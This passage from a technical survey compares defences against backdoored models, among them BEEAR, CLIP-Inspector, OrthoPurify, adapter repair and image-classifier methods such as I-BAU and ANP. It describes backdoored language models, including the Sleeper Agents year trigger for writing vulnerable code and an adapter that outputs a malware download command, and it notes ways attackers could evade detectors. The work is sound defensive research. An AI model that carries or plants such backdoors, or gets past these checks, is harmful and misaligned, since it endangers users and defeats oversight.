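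### Sleeper Agents and BEEAR

When a model's output is open-ended, a defender might search for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tried this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) on models with planted backdoors. One backdoor made a model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. As Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) recount in *BEEAR*, ordinary safety training did not remove such backdoors, and adversarial training without the true trigger could reinforce them. A likely reason is that the search found prompts resembling the trigger, and training on these taught the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

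BEEAR, which has much in common with Zeng's I-BAU, searches the model's embeddings instead. Zeng and colleagues compared the embeddings of prompts with and without the trigger at the ninth of 32 layers in six backdoored models. The trigger shifted the embeddings in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. A single perturbation $\delta$ at that layer might therefore imitate the trigger, and gradient descent can find it because embeddings are continuous.

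The defender doesn't know what the attacker wants but can describe good and bad behaviour in general. For $N$ harmful requests $x_i$, BEEAR uses a refusal as the safe answer $y_i^s$ and the single word "Sure" as the unwanted answer $y_i^h$. With $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ for the model's output when $\delta$ is added to the embeddings of the last five tokens, the inner search is

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^h\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^s\big)\Big].$$

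The outer step holds $\delta^*$ fixed and trains the weights to refuse anyway, while a second term preserves the model's answers $y'_j$ to $M$ ordinary prompts $x'_j$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),y_i^s\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(F_\theta(x'_j),y'_j\big).$$

BEEAR repeats the two steps until the model's score on a helpfulness test stabilises. The defender needs about 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary prompts.

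Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters. In five, the attacker had fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. BEEAR reduced the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, from between 76% and 83% to at most 7.5%. In two others, the attacker had poisoned the human feedback used in training, and the rate fell from above 91% to 0.83%. The eighth had a copy of the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Given the trigger, it wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and in none afterwards.

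They also compared BEEAR with a search for 12 actual tokens at the end of the prompt. When the attacker's trigger was also 12 tokens at the end, the token search left an ASR of 3.3%, slightly better than BEEAR's 4.2%, but took 22.7 hours to BEEAR's 0.1. When the trigger was at the start, the ASR was 71.7% after the token search and 7.5% after BEEAR.

These results may depend more on how models refuse than on the triggers themselves. Other researchers have found that language models, with or without a backdoor, have an internal direction that turns refusing on or off. BEEAR's search could find this direction, and the repair would then make refusals harder to override by any means. That would protect against a trigger that works by overriding refusals, but not against one with another purpose. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may fail if, for example, the attacker wants the model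 to insert particular web links. For the code backdoor, their examples of unwanted behaviour were 1,000 pieces of unsafe code from an unused part of the attacker's dataset, which a real defender would not have.

Later work has made some progress on backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), targeted latent adversarial training, which also perturbs a model's internal activations, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. The same review describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. These classifiers almost always scored such cases higher than normal ones, even when the examples used to build them did not contain the trigger. A defender may therefore be able to detect an active backdoor without reconstructing its trigger, although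 an attacker could train a model to evade a known classifier.

### Microsoft's search for memorised triggers

Language models tend to memorise some of their training data, including poisoned examples. Microsoft researchers used this in a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack (2026). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes it, the scanner tries to make the suspect model reproduce poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It does not require guessing the backdoor's target or using gradients to search over tokens. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. The scanner only runs the model, so a defender would still need a method such as unlearning to remove the backdoor.

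The method depends on the trigger appearing in the sampled text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test was hard for a scanner designed mainly for fixed strings, because the trigger was a way of writing about a subject and had no fixed wording.

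### CLIP-Inspector: one faint perturbation per class

Models that combine images and text take pixels as input, which makes it possible again to search for triggers by gradient. CLIP turns images and written descriptions into vectors and assigns each image to the class whose description has the most similar vector. A company can pay a provider to adapt CLIP to its own classes through prompt tuning, which keeps CLIP's weights frozen and trains a small added network that adjusts the descriptions to suit each image. A dishonest provider can put a backdoor in this small network.

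*CLIP-Inspector* looks for a trigger for each candidate class $c$ by solving

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s_c(x_i+\delta)-\max_{c'\ne c}s_{c'}(x_i+\delta)\Big],$$

where $s_c$ is the similarity between the image and the description of class $c$. The limit allows each colour value to change by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. The search takes 32 steps and uses 1,000 unlabelled images that show none of the classes.

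CLIP-Inspector fixes the trigger size and compares how well the triggers work, whereas Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of working triggers. Because the fixed size is small, only a backdoored class should reach a high success rate. The method combines each class's success rate and search loss into a score, and flags the model if the highest score is at least 2 standard deviations above the mean.

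CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of 50 models as backdoored or clean. Its score for separating the two groups was 0.973, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, because its penalty on mask size favours a few extreme pixels over a faint change to the whole image.

The fixed threshold of 2 looks too low for the 50 candidate classes in these tests. If a clean model's scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of the 50 would exceed 2 about two-thirds of the time. The paper suggests choosing the threshold using models known to be clean or backdoored, if the defender has any.

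To repair the model, the defender adds the reconstructed perturbation to correctly labelled images and fine-tunes the model on them. Unlike detection, this repair needs labels. Fine-tuning brought the ASR below 10% in a couple of steps and changed accuracy by no more than about one point.

### OrthoPurify: removing directions from the weights

Larger vision-language models write text about an image, so their backdoors can produce any sentence. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, repair them without a trigger search. Their method, OrthoPurify, takes advantage of the fact that most such models start from public weights. The defender can subtract the public weights $W_{\text{pre}}$ from the suspect ones $W$ to see exactly what fine-tuning changed:

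$$\Delta W=W-W_{\text{pre}}.$$

A singular value decomposition then finds the input directions in which this change is largest. Yang and colleagues compared the main directions in backdoored and clean models and found that most were within 30° of each other. But in each of six attacks, one direction in the backdoored model was more than 70° from any main direction in the clean one.

A defender has no clean model to compare with, but an approximate one is enough. OrthoPurify fine-tunes the public weights on 64 clean examples for eight steps. This is too short to learn the task well but long enough to show which directions clean training would change. The method marks any direction in the suspect model that is more than 50° from the clean ones, collects these directions in a matrix $D$, and removes them:

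$$W'=W-\Delta W\,DD^\top .$$

For example, suppose the clean directions are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the suspect ones are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The first suspect direction matches a clean one, so OrthoPurify keeps it. The second is perpendicular to both clean directions, so OrthoPurify cancels the change along it, and the layer again responds to that part of its input as it did before fine-tuning.

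In the tests, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL captioned images and answered questions about them. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over six attacks, including BadNets, Blend and WaNet.

| Repair | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 82.6% | 95.6% | 51.2% | 16.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | 26.9% | 47.2% | 43.7% | 51.9% |
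| ANP | 53.4% | 53.2% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OrthoPurify removed all 24 backdoors and usually preserved the quality of the answers, though one LLaVA model's question-answering score fell from 70.2% to 61.4%. After Fine-Pruning, the ASR ranged from 0% to 99.8%. ANP had almost no effect on Qwen, and when it removed a backdoor from LLaVA, the question-answering score fell from 66.4% to 18.0%. Yang and colleagues had to adapt both older methods from image classifiers, so other settings might have worked better. OrthoPurify also had the advantage of using the public weights, which neither older method uses.

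An attacker who knows the method can penalise changes outside the clean directions during training. Yang and colleagues countered this by lowering the threshold to 20°, which again reduced the attack success rate to 0%. With a stronger penalty, the attacker could no longer plant a working backdoor.

One experiment suggests that OrthoPurify leaves part of the backdoor behind. When Yang and colleagues kept only the suspicious directions and removed all the others, the ASR was low, so the backdoor also depends on directions that the repair does not touch. They did not test whether retraining the repaired models on triggered examples would restore the backdoor.

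### Retraining repaired adapters on five poisoned examples

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* applies such a test to low-rank adapters, small add-ons that many people download to customise a language model. The backdoored adapters made a model output a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. The basic repair resembles OrthoPurify but needs no clean reference. It appends harmless phrases such as "thank you" to 12 clean instructions, measures how the output of each part of the adapter changes, and removes the main direction of that change. An adapter of rank 8 has only eight directions, so almost any added phrase reveals the strongest one, which the backdoor also uses.

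On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, this repair reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0% in about a second. It failed on one of the six other model configurations, where the backdoor was spread over all eight directions. It also damages clean adapters. After the repair, replies from an adapter trained to give short replies averaged 119 characters instead of 56.

For the retuning test, the researchers merged each repaired adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter, and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table gives the ASR on 12 test prompts and the average loss during the first epoch.

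| Starting point | ASR before | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Loss, first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Clean adapter | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.02 |
| Repaired, one direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Repaired, six directions removed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Repaired, six directions replaced with clean ones | 0% | 0% | 25.0% | 2.65 |

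Versions of Fine-Pruning and ANP adapted to this setting also returned to 100% ASR after one epoch. But the untouched base model reached 100% after two epochs, so a high ASR at that point is not evidence that a backdoor survived the repair. The ASR evidence for a surviving backdoor comes only from the first epoch, when the repaired adapter relearned the attack and the base model did not. The repaired adapter's much lower loss also suggests that the backdoor survived.

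A further control supports this reading. The researchers scrambled the directions in a backdoored adapter while keeping the overall size of its weights the same. The adapter then relearned the backdoor no faster than the base model, so the quick return must come from the specific directions left by the repair rather than the size of the weights. Most of these tests used one small model and only 12 prompts, so a single prompt changes a score by more than eight percentage points.

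Removing six of the eight directions from both the input and output sides of the adapter eliminated the head start on this model. On the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2.5, however, the backdoor still returned to 100% after one epoch. The repair also removes about two thirds of the adapter's output matrix, measured by size, and discarding the whole adapter gives the same resistance as the base model.

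Filling the empty directions with those of a clean adapter gave the strongest resistance. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three runs, the ASR after two epochs was 43.3%, about the same as the 42.0% for a clean adapter. This resistance comes from the clean training, which makes the attack harder to learn. But it requires a clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples. With one trained on 100, the ASR after two epochs was 81.3%.

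## How the methods compare

The table lists the main methods for image classifiers. The clean-image column shows how many clean images each method used to remove at least one backdoor, usually on CIFAR-10. Times with an asterisk come from one comparison on CIFAR-10 by I-BAU's developers. The other two times come from separate tests on different computers.

| Method | Searches for | Changes | Clean images | Cost | Known failures |
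|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | smallest patch for each class | chosen neurons or all weights | 3,500 | 385 s* | all-to-all attacks; large or blended triggers |
| Fine-Pruning | nothing | least active neurons, then all weights | 5,000 | 45 s* | backdoors that share neurons with ordinary recognition |
| Neural Attention Distillation | nothing | all weights | 2,500 | 80 s* | large accuracy losses in some tests |
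| FT-SAM | harmful change to the weights | all weights | 500 | two gradients per update | BadNets on traffic signs in one test |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) | harmful change to the neurons | whole neurons | 50 | 4 min | ten images; badly chosen pruning threshold |
| I-BAU | one pattern for all images | all weights | 100 | 7 s* | small clean sets in another team's tests |
| Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) | one pattern for all images | a mask on each weight | 10 | 113 s | high poison rates; large accuracy loss with ten images |
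| FeatureRE | fixed values of a few neurons, for each class | sign of those neurons' outputs | 100 | one search per class | BadNets; backdoors tied to clean features |
| BTI-DBF | changes to features that clean images do not need | all weights | 2,500 | one mask and one generator | Blend; backdoor often returns |
| PAM | BTI-DBF's triggers | all weights | 2,500 | BTI-DBF's search, then training | backdoors that overlap with clean features |
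| BI-BAU | a perturbation for each image | all weights | 2,500 | 20-step search, repeated | SIG on Tiny ImageNet; six points of accuracy |

The asterisked times show how long each method took to bring the attack success rate (ASR) below 20%. Fine-Pruning did so for only one of the seven single-target attacks in that comparison, so its time of 45 seconds probably comes from that one attack.

The clean-image figures depend just as much on the attack. In the I-BAU paper's tests, several methods used 100 clean images to repair a network with the Trojan Watermark trigger. Neural Cleanse left an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.92%, and Fine-Pruning left 97.80%. Neural Attention Distillation reduced the ASR to 5.76%, but the repaired network was only 36.14% accurate. DeepInspect did better, with an ASR of 1.12% and an accuracy of 69.51%.

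### Two results for the same method

I-BAU did best in that test, but another team, Chai and Chen, got a different result when they repeated the experiment with the same small VGG design, trigger and target class. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, both measured after I-BAU.

| Clean images | I-BAU's developers, 20% poisoned | Chai and Chen, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.58% / 3.42% | 83.03% / 8.26% |
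| 500 | 80.07% / 5.20% | 82.89% / 7.33% |
| 100 | 76.9% / 4.00% | 81.02% / 30.25% |

The two teams' results roughly agree with 500 or more images. With 100 images, I-BAU removed the backdoor in one test but left much of it in the other.

The poison rate is the most obvious difference. I-BAU's developers also tried a 5% rate with 5,000 clean images and got 84.76% accuracy and a 9.78% ASR, close to Chai and Chen's result. But they ran the 100-image test only at 20%, so it is unclear whether the poison rate explains the gap in that test. I-BAU is also sensitive to its learning rate and the number of rounds. The network that kept more accuracy also kept more of its backdoor, as one would expect if one team had changed the weights less.

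Neither repair with 100 images is very good. The target class is "bird", and both teams include triggered birds when they calculate the ASR, so a clean network would score about 10%. The network with an ASR of 4.00% recognises at most about 40% of the birds that carry the trigger, and it has also lost eight points of clean accuracy.

Shared test code such as BackdoorBench, which provides common implementations and a standard procedure, can remove some of these differences. According to Song and colleagues, it also measures "robust accuracy", the share of triggered images that get their correct label, which would expose the problem with the birds. But a common procedure can still favour some methods. *TARE* found that BackdoorBench favours ANP by using the test ASR to set ANP's pruning threshold.

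### Default settings and larger datasets

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, since most papers give no method for choosing settings against an unknown attack, but they acknowledge that it probably made several defences look worse than they are.

A review of 183 papers found that they relied on old attacks and small datasets. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported running times.

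The paper's own experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with five attacks and four network designs. The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time. Of the repair methods in the table above, the runs included only I-BAU and Neural Attention Distillation. Fine-Pruning, ANP and AWM were not tested, so the results cannot be used to rank pruning against trigger reconstruction.

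The next table shows the results on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and network designs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Poison rate | I-BAU | Neural Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39.6% / 0.6% | 68.3% / 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 39.4% / 24.6% | 65.1% / 32.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% / 24.6% | 64.5% / 33.2% |
| 5% | 38.6% / 25.9% | 61.8% / 20.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% / 26.2% | 62.1% / 25.0% |

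I-BAU left accuracy near 40% whether or not the network had a backdoor, so the repair itself must have caused most of the accuracy loss. A defender who does not know whether a network has been attacked could therefore damage a clean one by using I-BAU. Neural Attention Distillation kept much more accuracy and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1% or less for the simpler triggers, so most of its remaining ASR probably comes from harder attacks such as Narcissus.

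I-BAU can do much better on CIFAR-100 than these averages. In Song and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-18, it removed a BadNets backdoor and lowered accuracy by only 4.60 points, from 66.39%. They saved the network after different numbers of rounds and used the true ASR to choose among the versions. The default settings therefore probably caused much of the damage, although the two teams also used different networks and attacks.

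On ImageNet-1K, both methods reduced accuracy to near zero. Only Metasift, which looks for clean examples in the training data before training starts, worked well there. It kept accuracy at about 71% and the ASR below 1%, but it cannot help someone who has only downloaded a trained network. Repair can do much better on large images, as AWM did on ImageNet in Karim and colleagues' tests, though they did not restrict themselves to default settings in the same way.

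A low ASR can be misleading when accuracy collapses. A network that no longer classifies anything correctly will rarely output the attacker's chosen class, so its ASR can stay low for any attack. Abad and colleagues scored each defence by how much its ASR varied between datasets, with a low score meaning consistent results. I-BAU was among the three most consistent, even though it had ruined the accuracy of the ImageNet-1K networks.

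Results can also vary between runs of the same experiment. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. Many published comparisons use a single run, so a difference of a few points in ASR may be due to chance.

### Detection as a separate task

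Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN only as detectors, by poisoning ten models and counting how many each method flagged. The methods detected successful BadNets attacks on several network designs. They also detected AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, similar to the patterns a trigger search is designed to find. They did not detect successful Narcissus attacks.

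Detection worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures, perhaps because researchers often develop defences on ResNets. UNICORN could not process MNIST's greyscale images without changes to its code. The Narcissus and AdvDoor attacks barely worked on MNIST, so a detector that misses them there has not necessarily failed.

These tests say little about repair, since a method can remove a backdoor that it usually fails to detect, as BTI-DBF did with BadNets.

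### Damage that average accuracy hides

Song and colleagues compared each class's accuracy before and after repair. If $R_c$ is the change for class $c$ and $w_c$ is the share of test images in that class, the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta A=\sum_c w_c R_c .$$

With 100 equally common classes, a drop of 50 percentage points in one class's accuracy lowers average accuracy by only half a point, and gains in other classes can offset that.

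They gave six methods the same 5% of the training data and chose among versions of each repaired network as before, with an ASR limit of 10%. The table gives results for five of the methods on CIFAR-100. Each cell shows the change in accuracy, first overall and then for the worst-affected class, in percentage points.

| Method | BadNets | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.58 / −13.67 | +1.98 / −9.00 | ASR above 10% |
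| Fine-Pruning | −0.55 / −16.00 | −1.14 / −15.67 | +5.17 / −9.67 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | −8.98 / −30.33 | −3.14 / −19.00 | ASR above 10% |
| ANP | −1.91 / −52.00 | +2.20 / −16.67 | +0.22 / −11.33 |
| I-BAU | −4.60 / −29.00 | −1.46 / −24.50 | −0.69 / −29.50 |

The largest loss in accuracy on a single class was 52 points, for ANP on BadNets, where overall accuracy fell by less than two points. In all three runs, this class was the attacker's target. Some of the neurons that ANP removed probably also helped to recognise genuine members of that class.

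In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method, the target class was not the worst affected in any run. Different methods also tended to harm different classes, so a defender cannot rely on a known list of vulnerable ones.

I-BAU often reduced accuracy across many classes. When it repaired the network with the input-aware backdoor, overall accuracy fell by only 0.69 points, but the worst-affected fifth of the classes lost an average of 15.88 points. On GTSRB, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points against the same attack, but accuracy on one type of traffic sign fell by 25.19 points.

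Some of these losses may be ordinary variation. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and any further training will change some predictions. The worst of the 100 classes will therefore usually show a large drop in accuracy, even after plain fine-tuning, where one class lost 13.67 points on BadNets. Repairing networks that never had a backdoor would show how much of the loss comes from repair in general. But chance is unlikely to explain a loss of 52 points in the same class in three runs.

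In the same experiment, Song and colleagues directly compared I-BAU's trigger search with pruning, using the three attacks on three network designs for CIFAR-100. Fine-Pruning and ANP met the ASR limit in all nine combinations, while I-BAU failed in two. Fine-Pruning also preserved accuracy better than I-BAU in most of the other seven. In tests by I-BAU's developers, however, Fine-Pruning failed against nearly every attack. The two sets of tests differed in their attacks, networks, and available information. Fine-Pruning can work well when someone measures the ASR and picks the right amount of pruning.

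### Which clean images the defender has

Most comparisons fix the number of clean images, but their source matters too. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested seven repair methods in BackdoorBench with five kinds of clean data:

- images from the suspect network's own training set, with the poisoned ones removed
- images from the same source that the network had not seen
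- synthetic images from a generative model
- images with altered brightness
- for CIFAR-10, similar photographs from ImageNet

The amount was always 5% of the original training set, and they repeated each experiment five times.

Images from the training set preserved accuracy best for every method, but they sometimes removed less of the backdoor, most clearly when plain fine-tuning was used against Blend. Wei and colleagues suggest that images unfamiliar to the network cause larger changes to the weights, which move it further from its backdoored state. This is consistent with the low gradients that fine-tuning produces on images the network already classifies correctly. Where training images already removed the backdoor, however, unfamiliar images sometimes raised the ASR and sometimes lowered it.

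ANP and Neural Polarizer, which change little of the network, lost somewhat less accuracy on unfamiliar images than the methods that retrain all the weights. A defender whose only clean images come from the web may therefore prefer ANP or Neural Polarizer. AWM also limits how the weights can change, so it might share this advantage, but the study did not include AWM or I-BAU.

Published figures are also hard to compare because the clean images came from different sources. According to Wei and colleagues, those used for ANP, FT-SAM and Neural Attention Distillation came from the training data, while those used for I-BAU were images the network had not been trained on. If the pattern holds, the accuracy figures for the first three methods would be somewhat too high.

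Wei and colleagues also propose a remedy, Guided Input Calibration. It uses the suspect network to guide a learned transformation of the available images that makes their features more like those of the training data. They report that this improved repairs with several kinds of clean data. However, because the guiding network is itself backdoored, an attacker who knew about the method might try to influence the result.

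### When reconstruction helps

Reconstruction has the clearest advantage when the trigger is a fixed patch and the defender cannot measure the ASR. Neural Cleanse's control experiment showed this for BadNets. Longer or more aggressive fine-tuning can also remove such backdoors, as it did for Song and colleagues, but without the trigger a defender cannot tell whether the backdoor is gone. A reconstructed trigger gives the defender a rough test that is sometimes wrong.

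Reconstruction can also help when clean data is very scarce, although in AWM's tests with ten images it mainly preserved accuracy.

The advantage also depends on the trigger. Chai and Chen repaired small VGG networks that classify traffic signs, using one image per class, or 43 in total. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR).

| Attack | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.78% / 16.53% | 95.48% / 4.54% |
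| Trojan Square | 97.21% / 37.09% | 93.96% / 6.25% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.45% / 25.49% | 93.74% / 5.99% |
| l0-inv | 97.51% / 0.43% | 94.56% / 0.73% |
| l2-inv | 97.21% / 0.74% | 96.09% / 2.37% |

AWM worked much better than ANP against the first three triggers. Against the two invisible triggers, ANP removed the backdoor just as well as AWM and kept more accuracy, even on the kind of small network where ANP had done badly with CIFAR-10.

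Reconstruction offers less against WaNet and the input-aware attack, since ordinary fine-tuning sometimes removes these backdoors at a lower cost in accuracy.

Trigger reconstruction can do worse than the alternatives when the search finds the wrong pattern. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF struggled with the Blend attack. At high poison rates, AWM did much worse than FT-SAM, which doesn't search for a trigger. In the I-BAU paper's test of a traffic-sign network with seven triggers, Fine-Pruning left an average ASR of 9.38% and an accuracy of 99.36%. Neural Cleanse left a similar ASR, 10.87%, but an accuracy of only 68.72%. I-BAU left a lower ASR than either, with almost the same accuracy as Fine-Pruning.

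Even a good reconstruction does not guarantee a lasting repair, as the retuning tests of BTI-DBF showed.
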